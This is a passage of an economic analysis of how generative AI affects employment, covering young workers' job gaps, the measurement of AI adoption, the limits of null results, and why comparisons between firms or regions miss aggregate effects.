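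The New York Fed's 64% figure and the payroll result can both be right, because the first concerns unemployment among young graduates as a whole and the second concerns a difference between occupations. Remote work may even have helped AI spread. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

Some of the decline in young graduates' job prospects began long before ChatGPT. In a talk covered by Business Journal Daily's *Job advantage for college grads shrinks, economic adviser says*, Kaymak explained that before 2000, graduates aged 22 to 27 found work faster than people with only a high-school education, but that this advantage has since been disappearing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge research showing that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT. A decline that began 25 years ago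 cannot by itself explain a gap that opened within four years, but it is a reason not to attribute every graduate's long job search to AI.

A general hiring freeze is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the employment gap between young workers in more and less exposed jobs. In a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, people with jobs keep them and new entrants suffer most. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of the people who take them first enter the workforce at 22 or later. A general freeze would therefore look like a problem specific to exposed young workers. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap both among jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

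The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* weighs weaker overall demand for labour against other possible causes, including rising demand for AI jobs and a decline in the foreign-born population. CIO Dive reports that two of the bank's economists, Rodgers and Kassens, attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24 to growing demand for the skills that AI jobs need. This effect of AI differs from displacement because the employer still wants to hire someone but has raised the standard. A course in using AI might help people who fall short of that standard, but it would do little for those whose would-be employers no longer need junior staff.

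### What this establishes about the present

By mid-2026, AI had not caused a fall large enough to show in total employment across exposed occupations. Young people's employment in those occupations had fallen relative to other occupations, mainly because firms hired fewer young people. The evidence for this is strongest in professional, information and financial services, where two independent sources agree on the size of the gap.

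AI probably explains part of the gap, especially since 2024. The gap kept widening after interest rates fell and the pandemic boom unwound, and it is concentrated where people delegate tasks to AI. Smith (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, written for the Dallas Fed. Nobody has established how much of the gap AI explains. Subtracting a quarter for interest rates and half for education would not give the answer, because these explanations overlap, and the occupations that employ graduates, allow remote work and are highly exposed to AI are largely the same.

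The payroll study found that the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. If it kept growing at that rate, it would exceed 30% by 2030, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues explicitly decline to make such a forecast. The gap could be the start of a permanent fall in demand for human work. It could also close within a few years if firms find new uses for junior workers, as employers did for the young women who could no longer become telephone operators.

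## Measuring AI use, and how much job loss the null results leave possible

Some studies that found no effect of AI on employment may have missed a real one because people still used AI for only a small part of their work. To judge whether this happened, researchers need to know how much people used it. Economists who studied factory robots could count the machines and sort them by function. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on work, explains that researchers can't count general-purpose AI this way because people use the same software for different tasks from one hour to the next. Researchers rely instead on task ratings, chat logs, worker surveys, firm surveys and spending records.

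### What each measure misses

People or AI models produce exposure scores by rating whether AI could help with each task. The scores cover every occupation, including those where nobody uses AI yet, but they go out of date. Bick and colleagues note that one widely used rating method gives notably different scores when researchers apply it to newer models. The scores are also a poor guide to which individuals use AI. In Bick and colleagues' survey, a worker's detailed occupation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in who uses generative AI, and exposure scores capture only about half of that share. A study that compares occupations would therefore treat a paralegal who uses AI all day the same as a colleague who never uses it.

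Chat logs record real use. AI companies sample conversations and classify each by the task it seems to involve, usually without knowing the user's job. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages are classified as "edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which the official US database lists that task. A lawyer who asks for help wording a contract is drafting a legal document, but the classifier labels the request as editing. Bick and colleagues compared the mix of tasks in logs from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot with that in their own survey. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4.

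Worker surveys also cover people who don't use AI, whom usage logs miss. Bick and colleagues question about 5,000 US adults each quarter and show each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation. Their figures are a lower bound on adoption because people report only the use they are aware of, and some may not realize that an email program that finishes their sentences is using AI. Surveys can also show opposite trends. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, one recent survey found that use of generative AI for work had fallen, while two others found that it was still rising.

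Spending records, such as those Stevens used to study firms that replaced freelancers, don't depend on anyone's memory. However, they leave out free tools and may not separate the price of AI features from that of the software they come with. They also understate growth in use, because the price of AI is falling. A firm that spends the same amount after the price halves is buying twice as much.

### Agents that work with nobody present

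All of these measures can miss or understate the use of AI that runs without a worker. Suppose the phone company connects an AI system to its support line, where it handles 10,000 contacts a week. The remaining staff can truthfully report that they spend no time using AI. A firm survey would record one adopter whether the system handled ten contacts or 10,000. Chat logs would omit the system unless the AI supplier also released data on traffic from other companies' software. An accountant might file the bill under telephone services.

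This kind of use is growing. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that in June its agent Codex generated 64% of the text, measured in tokens, that Codex and ChatGPT together produced for enterprise customers. Virtualization Review (2026) notes, in its account of a related OpenAI study, that the amount of text an AI system produces is not a measure of completed work or economic value, so agents did not necessarily do 64% of the work.

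Agents also make it unclear what counts as an hour of AI use. Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds, while the median session that produces one in its agent Claude Code contains a single human prompt. If the agent then works for an hour while the user does something else, the user might report an hour of AI use or two minutes. At OpenAI, the median employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours a day in June 2026, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). At the 99th percentile they ran for 71 hours a day, which is possible only because people run many agents at once. OpenAI's staff are far from typical, but where others work this way, the hours workers report will become a worse measure of how much AI is doing.

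### How the choice of platform changes the estimate

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, tested how much the choice of AI-use data affects employment estimates. Using US survey records from 2015 to 2024, with 13.1 million observations of workers, they estimated whether employment changed more after 2022 in occupations with higher exposure to AI. They did this with ten exposure measures built from Claude and Copilot conversations, changing only the measure each time. All ten estimates were negative, but the largest was 1.9 times the smallest.

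Even the release date of the Claude data changed the estimate. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points with the earliest release and by 0.22 points with the latest, although the employment records were the same.

The estimated effect on employment could also change sign depending on the source of the usage data. Yin and Ogut weighted task ratings by how often each occupation's tasks came up in Claude conversations, using data first from Claude's consumer service and then from businesses that connect to the model through their own software. They estimated a significant fall in employment with the consumer data in each release they compared. With the business data they estimated a rise too small to distinguish from zero, so the reversal is not evidence that AI created jobs.

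Their explanation is that the scores partly measure who uses the platform. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business ones. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations. Collecting more conversations from the same users wouldn't correct this imbalance. The consumer and business results could also differ because the two groups use Claude differently. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that coding was moving from the chat service, where people tend to work alongside the model, to more automated workflows in business software.

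Yin and Ogut adjusted the scores to match the occupational mix of the whole workforce. The estimated fall in employment shrank by 42% for Copilot, whose users' occupations are closer to that mix, but remained statistically significant. For the main Claude-based measure, it shrank by 93% and became indistinguishable from zero. They argue that the true effect lies between the original and adjusted estimates. This holds only if the tasks people bring to a platform are skewed in the same direction as the occupations, which no current data can confirm.

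The adjustment also changes which workers appear to be at risk. Before it, the most exposed occupations included statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries. Afterwards, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers ranked highest. If a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund followed the unadjusted ranking, 39% of the money would go to occupations that the adjusted ranking doesn't class as exposed.

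This problem has little direct bearing on the 19% employment gap among young workers in the payroll study, because that study grouped occupations by ratings of their tasks. It matters more for the finding that young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations where users delegate tasks to Claude. But the researchers measured delegation as the share of an occupation's conversations in which users delegate tasks, which depends less on how many people in the occupation use Claude.

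### How a new question nearly doubled adoption

Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about use in any business function. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, reports that measured adoption was 10% in September under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new one. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that the old question missed areas such as finance, sales and customer service, where AI can automate work without being part of production.

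According to Allen, the new wording also raised measured adoption more in manufacturing (159%) than in professional services (47%). If the two series are joined, AI use in manufacturing appears to jump within weeks.

According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the error had already misled researchers in the other direction when several early papers took the low Census figures as evidence that firms were slow to adopt AI. The paper suggests that even the new figure may be too low. In Europe, where statisticians ask firms about eight specific AI technologies, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. If the same ratio held in the United States, about 34% of firms would already have been using AI in early 2025.

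The figure also depends on whether one counts firms or workers. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found that the adoption rate was 18% when they counted all firms equally and 32% when they weighted firms by number of employees. Allen reports a much higher figure from a survey of executives.

| What the survey counted | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
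| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
| Firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 | 17% |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers at firms whose executives report using AI | November 2025 | 78% |

In these figures, a firm where one manager drafts emails with AI counts the same as an equally large firm that has automated its billing. Estimating how many jobs AI could have replaced so far requires knowing how many hours of work are involved.

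### How many hours AI takes up and saves

The best available figures on hours come from the same quarterly survey that Bick and colleagues use. The share of working hours that involve generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in mid-2026. Average hours of AI use per user stayed flat, so the increase came from more people using it.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) measure the time saved by asking people who used generative AI for work in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. They count everyone else as having saved nothing. By this measure, the saving rose from 1.4% in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.2% in mid-2026.

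Few people know how long a task would have taken by another method, so these are rough estimates. The answers also come in ranges, the highest being "more than 4" hours a week, so someone who saved five hours and someone who saved twenty would give the same answer. This matters because, as Lazer and colleagues found, a small minority of workers accounts for most of the time saved.

### What a null result can rule out

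A null result is an estimate that researchers cannot tell apart from zero. Suppose AI has cut employment in a heavily exposed group of occupations by 4%, and a study measures the change with a margin of error of plus or minus 5 percentage points. If the study's estimate is exactly right, its confidence interval runs from −9% to +1%, which includes zero, so the researchers report no significant effect. A study with this margin would find a significant fall only about one time in three, so in a group of 10 million workers it would usually miss the loss of 400,000 jobs.

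Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, checked whether existing null results have this weakness. They compared the results with an extreme case, called full conversion, in which all the time workers save with AI turns into lower employment. Full conversion would have reduced employment across the economy by about 2.2% by mid-2026.

To apply this to a comparison between occupations, they divided the time saved by the time spent using AI. The result was 0.36 over the period of their main comparison, so each hour with AI saved about 22 minutes. Under full conversion, an occupation that used AI for 10% of its hours would lose roughly 3.6% of its jobs.

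They then re-estimated a comparison by the Yale Budget Lab, using the official household survey from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in the more exposed occupations grew by about 1.3% more than in the less exposed ones, with a confidence interval from −5.0% to +7.6%. The lower end, the largest relative loss compatible with the data, corresponds on the assumptions below to losing roughly 3.9% of jobs for every 10% of hours spent using AI, or 0.39 on the scale where full conversion is 0.36. The data are therefore compatible with a loss slightly larger than full conversion, which would have lowered employment in the more exposed occupations by about 4.6% relative to the less exposed ones.

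A similar re-estimate of a study by Chandar gave a limit of 0.45, compared with 0.35 for full conversion. Meng and Chen also used a survey of employers to examine employment growth across 686 occupations. The standard error of that result would have to fall by 51% to 64% before it could exclude full conversion. That would normally take four to eight times as much data, but the official US classification has only 867 occupations.

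Most of the uncertainty comes from ordinary year-to-year fluctuations in employment within individual occupations, which are large enough to hide an effect of the size Meng and Chen were looking for. When they ran the Budget Lab comparison on 2015 to 2019, before generative AI was in use, the interval was nearly as wide, from −5.0% to +6.1%.

### How far to trust the comparison

The limit of 0.39 is so close to 0.36 that small changes in method could reverse the conclusion. In one version, Meng and Chen removed the 2015–2019 trend and at first ruled out full conversion, based on 499 simulated samples. With nearly two million samples, the limit settled at 0.38, which no longer ruled out full conversion. They acknowledge that they chose several details of the method after seeing the results.

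The calculation assumes that hours of AI use rise in proportion to an occupation's exposure score. If they rose a little over 10% more steeply, the data would exclude full conversion. But in the available evidence, which covers 22 broad groups of occupations, hours rose only about a quarter as steeply as assumed. Meng and Chen warn that data on broad groups cannot establish the pattern for detailed occupations. If the same pattern did hold for them, more and less exposed occupations would differ little in how much they used AI. The limit would then rise from 0.39 to about 1.7, and the null result would rule out almost no plausible loss.

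Meng and Chen also assume that an hour of AI use has the same effect on employment in every occupation, and that no other trend affects exposed occupations differently. They assume too that people who lose exposed jobs don't move into less exposed ones. Such moves would make the measured gap larger than the actual loss.

Full conversion isn't an upper limit on what AI could do to jobs either, because it includes only the time workers believe they saved. If the phone company's automated system replaces 50 support staff, the survey records no saving from it, since those who left no longer work there and those who stayed may never use it.

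Evidence from Denmark is more precise but covers a narrower question. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI with workplaces that did not. Meng and Chen calculate that the largest fall in young workers' share of jobs consistent with the Danish data would equal about a third of the time saved. If all the job losses fell on young workers, that would rule out the possibility that all the time saved turned into job losses. But if a workplace cut young and older staff in the same proportion, the young workers' share would stay the same and the comparison would miss the loss.

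### What follows for heavier use

Current null results are weak evidence about a future in which people use AI much more. If AI use reached 25% of working hours and each hour of use still saved 22 minutes, workers would save 9% of their time. The Budget Lab comparison is compatible both with firms cutting no jobs in response and with firms cutting 9% of jobs.

A null result would become more informative as AI use grew. If use doubled in every occupation, full conversion would produce a gap of about 9% in the same comparison. An estimate near zero with today's margin of error would then clearly rule out full conversion.

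The same uncertainty is not evidence of large hidden losses. The central estimate is a small relative gain for exposed occupations, and the interval extends further above zero than below it. The interval also excludes a relative fall of 10%, so AI could have already destroyed a tenth of exposed jobs only if employment in less exposed occupations fell too, or if the household survey is wrong. For total employment to have fallen by much more than 2%, AI would have to be doing a lot of work that employees don't report, or firms would have to be cutting more labour than AI saves them. Either is possible, but showing it would require data on what the automated systems did and how many people firms stopped employing as a result.

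## Why comparing firms or occupations does not give the effect on total employment

Even with much narrower confidence intervals, the studies described so far could not measure AI's effect on total employment. Most of them, including the one that found the 19% gap among young workers, compare more affected groups with less affected ones, so any effect AI had on both cancels out.

### What a comparison leaves out

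Suppose the percentage change in a group's employment is

change = a + b × AI use

Here b is the extra change that comes with a group's own use of AI, and a is the change common to all groups. Part of a comes from AI, which can change prices, household incomes and demand, and can take business away from firms whose rivals adopt it. This part is the missing intercept. The rest of a has nothing to do with AI. If one group uses AI (a value of 1) and another does not (a value of 0), the difference between them is

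(a + b) − a = b

The change in total employment, however, is

a + b × average AI use

So a comparison can measure b perfectly and still reveal nothing about a.

Two hypothetical firms each employ 100 people and serve 100 clients. One adopts AI, cuts its prices and takes 15 clients from the other. It now needs slightly fewer staff per client, so it serves 115 clients with 110 people. The other firm keeps 85 people for its remaining 85 clients. A study comparing the two firms would find that employment grew by 25 percentage points more at the adopter, but total employment fell from 200 to 195, or 2.5%. In the formula, a is −15, b is 25 and average AI use is one half. Multiplying b by average AI use and ignoring a would predict a 12.5% rise in total employment.

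Statisticians count total employment every month, so they would notice a fall from 200 to 195, but they cannot observe what the total would have been without AI. In the example, we know that the rival shrank because it lost clients to the adopter. With real data, a recession or bad management could have caused the same decline.

The lecture slides *From Cross-section to Aggregates* list the same problem in research on government spending, unemployment benefits and bank lending. By one well-known estimate, import competition explains a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment over the period studied. That estimate comes from scaling up a comparison between regions, a step the slides describe as valid only under strong assumptions.

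The error can also exaggerate the jobs lost to AI. Suppose an economy has 100 support workers and 100 care workers. AI eliminates ten support jobs, and six of the workers who lost them move into care while four stop working. Support employment has fallen by 10% and care employment has risen by 6%, a gap of 16 percentage points. Because half of all workers were in support, multiplying the gap by one half suggests that total employment fell by 8%, when it actually fell by 2%.

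A study that compares occupations could overstate the loss of jobs but understate the loss of pay. Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) gives the example of displaced factory workers who compete for service jobs and push down wages there. If pay falls by 5% in support and by 2% in care, the gap is only 3 percentage points, although workers in both occupations earn less.

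### What happens at firms that adopt AI

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark in late 2024 to survey 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as customer support, accounting and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared workers who used AI chatbots with similar workers who did not. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average differences in earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates ruled out effects larger than 2%.

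People's work had still changed. About 8% of users whose employers did nothing to encourage chatbot use had taken on new tasks because of the tools, compared with about 17% of those whose employers encouraged it. These tasks included checking AI output and writing rules for using AI. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job, which helps explain why their recorded hours did not fall.

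Young people's employment in exposed occupations has declined in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is evidence against the idea that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring juniors. AI could still be a cause of the decline. Employers without AI might hire fewer juniors because they expect to need fewer soon, or because they are losing business to employers that have it, and the comparison would miss either effect. Workers at the comparison workplaces also used AI. Around 40% had used a chatbot at work even where the employer offered no encouragement, tools or training.

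US firms that spend heavily on AI have grown faster than others. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked Ramp's records of payments to AI suppliers with employment histories from online professional profiles at 21,559 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and ranked adopters by their initial spending per employee. Over the first two years after adoption, employment in the top third was about 10% higher than at similar firms that had not yet adopted, and entry-level employment was 12% higher. The other adopters showed no detectable change.

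Kharazian and colleagues present evidence that a firm need not shrink when it adopts AI. They write that their results also counter predictions of broad job loss, but their study could not detect losses among the adopters' competitors. If heavy adopters employed a tenth of all workers, their 10% growth would add 1% to total employment, and a fall of about 1.1% across all other firms would cancel it.

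The earlier evidence that some firms replace freelancers with AI also came from Ramp's data, and Stevens avoids drawing a conclusion about total employment from it. Demand for people who install and maintain AI systems could grow faster than firms replace other workers. Those jobs might not be at the firms that stopped buying freelance work, so a study of the freelancers' former clients would miss them.

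In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 US firms to compare adopters of generative AI with other firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Adopters made up 3.7% of the firms but held about 16% of the jobs. From the start of 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment continued on its earlier path. The main cause was reduced hiring, as in the payroll data. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite the missing intercept as a reason not to apply the result to the whole economy.

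In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) studied 154 million employment records and 1.25 billion job advertisements across 41 countries. They examined foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI, presumably because a parent company's decision to adopt depends less on business conditions at its foreign affiliates. The junior share of the workforce fell at these affiliates relative to comparable ones, but mainly because they employed a larger number of senior staff. Total employment may have grown slightly.

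The junior share of employment can fall without any loss of junior jobs. If a firm with 30 juniors and 70 seniors hires ten more seniors, its junior share drops from 30% to about 27%. The share would also drop to about 27% if the firm instead cut four juniors and hired nobody.

| Study | Who adopted AI | Compared with | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers using chatbots | Similar workers not using them | No effect on earnings or hours above 2% |
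| Kharazian and colleagues | US firms with the highest AI spending per employee | Similar firms that adopted later | Employment up 10%, entry-level up 12% |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US firms advertising for staff to introduce AI | Firms that had not advertised | Junior employment down 9% |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Foreign affiliates of companies using AI | Comparable affiliates | Smaller junior share, mostly from senior growth |

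The two American studies used employment data from the same company, Revelio Labs, but found opposite results for junior staff. Firms that pay for AI subscriptions may differ greatly from firms that hire a specialist to reorganise their work, and Ramp's customers are not typical of American firms. Given this disagreement, it is risky to quote any one of these results as the effect of adopting AI, even on the firms that adopt it.

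### Firms that were already growing

A firm with more orders than it can handle has reason to hire people and to buy machines. Adoption and job growth would then occur together even if the machines created no jobs.

*Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2023) followed 57,110 French manufacturers, 859 of which imported robots, from 1994 to 2013. In a simple comparison, importing robots was associated with about 11% higher employment. But the importers had been growing faster than other firms for the five years before they bought the robots, and their lead in employment growth gradually disappeared afterwards.

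To separate the effect of robots from the effect of rising demand, Bonfiglioli and colleagues looked at firms that had good technical reasons to automate. These firms employed many people in jobs robots could do and belonged to industries where robots were easy to introduce. Employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, so the simple comparison was wrong to suggest that robots increased employment at the firms that adopted them.

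Kharazian and colleagues found that adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing, so they compared early adopters with firms that adopted later. This helps with lasting differences between firms but less with the timing of adoption. A software company that wins a large contract in March, for example, may buy AI tools and recruit staff that same month. Comparing adopters with firms that never adopted gave an even larger estimated gain, as one would expect if adopters tend to be growing firms anyway.

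Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment followed parallel paths at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. They also compared the gap between junior and senior employment at adopters with the same gap at other firms. This cancels out anything that affects a whole firm, such as a lost contract, but also any growth that AI brings to the whole firm. If AI led a firm to employ a tenth more juniors and a tenth more seniors, the estimate would be zero.

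In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied AI from 2010 to 2023, mostly before generative AI. They used the companies each firm usually recruits from to predict its AI adoption. For example, if a health insurer often hires from a retailer whose staff develop AI systems, some of those staff will bring AI to the insurer. Firms that adopted AI for this reason outgrew others by even more than in the simple comparison. Selection therefore does not always exaggerate the gains, though the method works only if the recruiting links affect growth in no other way.

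Within firms that used AI, employment in occupations whose tasks were more exposed to the firm's AI systems fell relative to other occupations, but the firms' growth largely offset this. Hampole and colleagues estimate that some occupations with little exposure, such as food preparation and serving, ended up with a smaller share of total employment because their employers did not use AI and grew more slowly. Food workers would therefore not be a suitable comparison group for a study that needs workers unaffected by AI. These estimates also cover only shares of employment, and an occupation can gain jobs while its share falls.

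### Asking firms about the effect on jobs

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses how their use of AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers were similar two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. Weighting firms by number of employees makes little difference.

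The survey records the direction of employment changes but not their size, so similar numbers of firms reporting increases and decreases do not show that job gains and losses are equal. Substitution is also becoming more intense where it occurs. Among firms whose AI had taken over employees' tasks, the share reporting that it had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1%. Firms reporting any such substitution are still only about a tenth of adopters.

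In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives near the end of 2025. Firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their workforce by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller firms expected a slight increase. Weighted to represent the economy, the answers imply a loss of about 502,000 jobs, or less than 0.4% of employment, with a confidence interval of about 262,000 to 741,000.

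Executives can consider things that outside researchers do not observe, such as a vacancy they decided not to advertise. They are less able to judge how other firms' use of AI affects their own workforce. In the two-firm example, the adopter's manager would report that AI had created ten jobs. The rival firm does not use AI, so its manager would truthfully report that using it had no effect. Their answers add up to a gain of ten jobs, although the two firms together lost five.

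In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, executives linked their productivity gains most closely to better products and to reaching or serving customers more effectively. Some of those customers probably came from competitors, so the worry is not just theoretical. Others may have bought something they would not otherwise have bought, in which case no competitor lost a sale. The survey does not separate these two sources of sales.

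### What robots did to adopters and their rivals

Industrial robots have been in use long enough for researchers to follow both the firms that bought them and their competitors. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) examined 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but these were large firms with about 20% of manufacturing employment. Hours worked grew by 10.9% more at the firms that bought robots than at other firms.

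The researchers then measured how much each firm competed with robot adopters, which varies even within the same main industry because firms sell different mixes of products. When adoption among a firm's competitors was 10 percentage points higher, its employment fell by 2.5%. This estimate gives larger firms more weight because they account for more of total employment. Weighting also reduces the adopters' own employment gain to about 3.5%, because the large gains were at smaller adopters.

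Since adopters accounted for about 20% of employment, their growth added 0.2 × 3.5% = 0.7% to employment in the industry. Losses from competition were 3.9%, so industry employment fell by 3.2% overall, even though the firms that bought robots grew.

This is almost exactly the pattern in the two-firm example, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of a 10-point rise in competitors' adoption runs from a fall of about 0.4% to a fall of about 4.6%. Acemoglu and colleagues also note that the calculation leaves out any jobs that higher productivity creates in other industries.

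Aghion, Antonin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about France. They found that automation raised employment at the firms that automated, and that losses at competitors did not fully offset the gain within the industry. Bonfiglioli and colleagues, whose own results are negative, attribute the difference to what counts as automation. The positive result is based on investment in industrial equipment in general, much of which may help workers rather than replace them.

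Foreign competition is a further explanation. *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, a Cato Institute research brief based on the work of Aghion and colleagues, points out that a French firm competing with foreign suppliers can win many new customers by cutting its prices. Some of the jobs its competitors lose are then abroad, where French statistics do not record them. French employment could rise even as total employment across all the competing countries fell. The same would apply to AI in services sold across borders, such as software or call-centre work, so other countries may not all be able to repeat an early adopter's experience.

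### From regions to a whole country

Comparing regions instead of firms captures more of automation's effects on employment. If a factory replaces workers with robots, its former staff spend less at local shops and hire fewer builders. The resulting job losses appear in the town's employment figures, as do job losses at rival firms in the town.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population with a job by 0.39 percentage points relative to other areas, or about six jobs per robot. Only about a third of the local losses were in manufacturing. The rest were mainly in sectors such as construction, retail and personal services, where robots did not do the work but local customers had less to spend.

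A regional comparison still misses effects that reach the whole country. Robots in Detroit can make cars cheaper for people in Florida, and households everywhere can own shares in the companies that profit. To include these effects, Acemoglu and Restrepo built a model in which areas trade goods and share income from capital. They chose values for two unknowns, how much labour supply responds to wages and how much robot supply responds to price, so that the model reproduced their local estimates. They then used the model to calculate the effect of robots spreading across the whole country.

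The estimated effect of one more robot per thousand workers shrank from 0.39 to 0.2 percentage points, or from six jobs lost per robot to 3.3, once it included benefits that areas with and without robots shared. The smaller estimate implies a national loss of about 400,000 jobs over the period. Applying the local estimate to the whole country would have given about 756,000, so in this case the comparison between areas exaggerated the loss.

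The lower figure depends on assumptions that the local data cannot test. The model uses estimates from other research that robots cut costs by about 30% and that each robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over. It also assumes values for how readily customers switch between products. Varying these numbers within reasonable limits made little difference to the result, but this does not test the effect of new tasks that appear in response to automation, which the model leaves out. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution with the national estimate than with the local one.

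Regional comparisons are likely to be harder for AI than for robots. An online support company can serve customers anywhere, so if it adopts AI and takes business from a competitor, the lost jobs may be in another state. Office work exposed to AI is also less geographically concentrated than car manufacturing, so regions differ less in their exposure. The income from AI may not return to the places that use it. In *Robots and Jobs* the gains to capital go to American households, whereas a Danish firm that subscribes to an American AI service sends part of its savings abroad.

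The result for heavy AI spenders shows how much the missing assumptions can matter. Suppose again that these firms employ a tenth of all workers and grow by 10% because of AI. The change in total employment then depends on how many jobs other firms lose for each job the adopters gain:

| Jobs lost elsewhere per job gained at adopters | Change in total employment |
|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0% |
| 0.5 | +0.5% |
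| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5, as in the two-firm example | −0.5% |
| 5.6, as in the French robot estimate | −4.6% |

Nothing suggests that AI will have the same ratio as robots in France, and the table leaves out jobs created when customers spend the money they save. But every row is compatible with the same 10% growth at adopters, so measuring that growth more precisely would not narrow the range.

Researchers can also try to estimate the common effect from changes over time. Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, propose a statistical method that estimates national effects and differences between groups together. They applied it to the effects of US government spending and stock-market gains on the economy. Applying it to AI would require changes in AI use that were not caused by the state of the economy, and enough national data to measure what followed. National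 data cover only about four years of generative AI, a period that also includes the end of the pandemic hiring boom and a steep rise in interest rates. Any current estimate of AI's effect on total employment therefore depends heavily on the model used to produce it.

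## Why early effects can differ from later ones

Even an exact measurement of AI's effect on total employment in 2026 might be a poor guide to its effect in 2036. As a forecast, it would be too pessimistic if AI removes jobs sooner than it helps create new ones, and too optimistic if firms have yet to cut work that AI can already do. Both conditions could hold at once.

### Old firms cut jobs before new firms hire

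A company with a support line can start using AI on it within months, because it already has customers and knows what a good answer looks like. Someone who uses AI to build a new product still has to find customers, and may work alone for a long time before hiring anybody. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that job losses therefore appear in payroll data before new jobs do.

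The spread of computers is a historical example. Between 1982 and 1998, US firms hiring their first employees added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of nearly a million a year. By 1998, firms founded in or after 1978 held 42.4% of payroll employment. Tracking only the older firms would have shown employment falling by 8% over those twenty years, even though total employment grew by 37 million jobs.

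Old firms shrink and new ones replace them in most periods, so these totals do not show that computers caused either change. Esposito and Zhang therefore compared 84 industries by how closely their workers' tasks matched automation patents. By 1982, older firms in industries with one standard deviation more exposure had lost extra jobs equal to about 5% of the industry's 1978 employment. By 1998, newer firms in those industries had gained an extra 5.9%, but the standard error was 7.2 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −8% to +20%. The early losses are well established, but there is only weak evidence that new firms in the same industries later made up for them.

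Esposito and Zhang also modelled the delay. In their model, AI makes computing 50% more efficient and cuts the effort of starting a new project by 25%. Firms save labour as soon as they use AI, but their existing products take time to win more customers.

| How the efficiency gain arrives | How existing products' sales adjust | Largest fall in paid hours | Hours recover after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | At once | 0.07% | About 4 years |
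| At once | Slowly | 4.58% | About 3 years |
| Over seven years | Slowly | 0.23% | About 7 years |
| Over seven years | Never | 0.59% | About 11 years |

In the second case, an accurate first-year measurement would show a loss of 4.6%, almost all of it temporary. In the third, the dip is too small for current data to detect. Esposito and Zhang looked for a link between AI exposure and job flows in 72 industries up to early 2026 and found none. They acknowledge that this result is consistent with both the gradual version of their model and no effect at all. But it counts against a sudden gain of this size, which would have caused a visible break in total employment.

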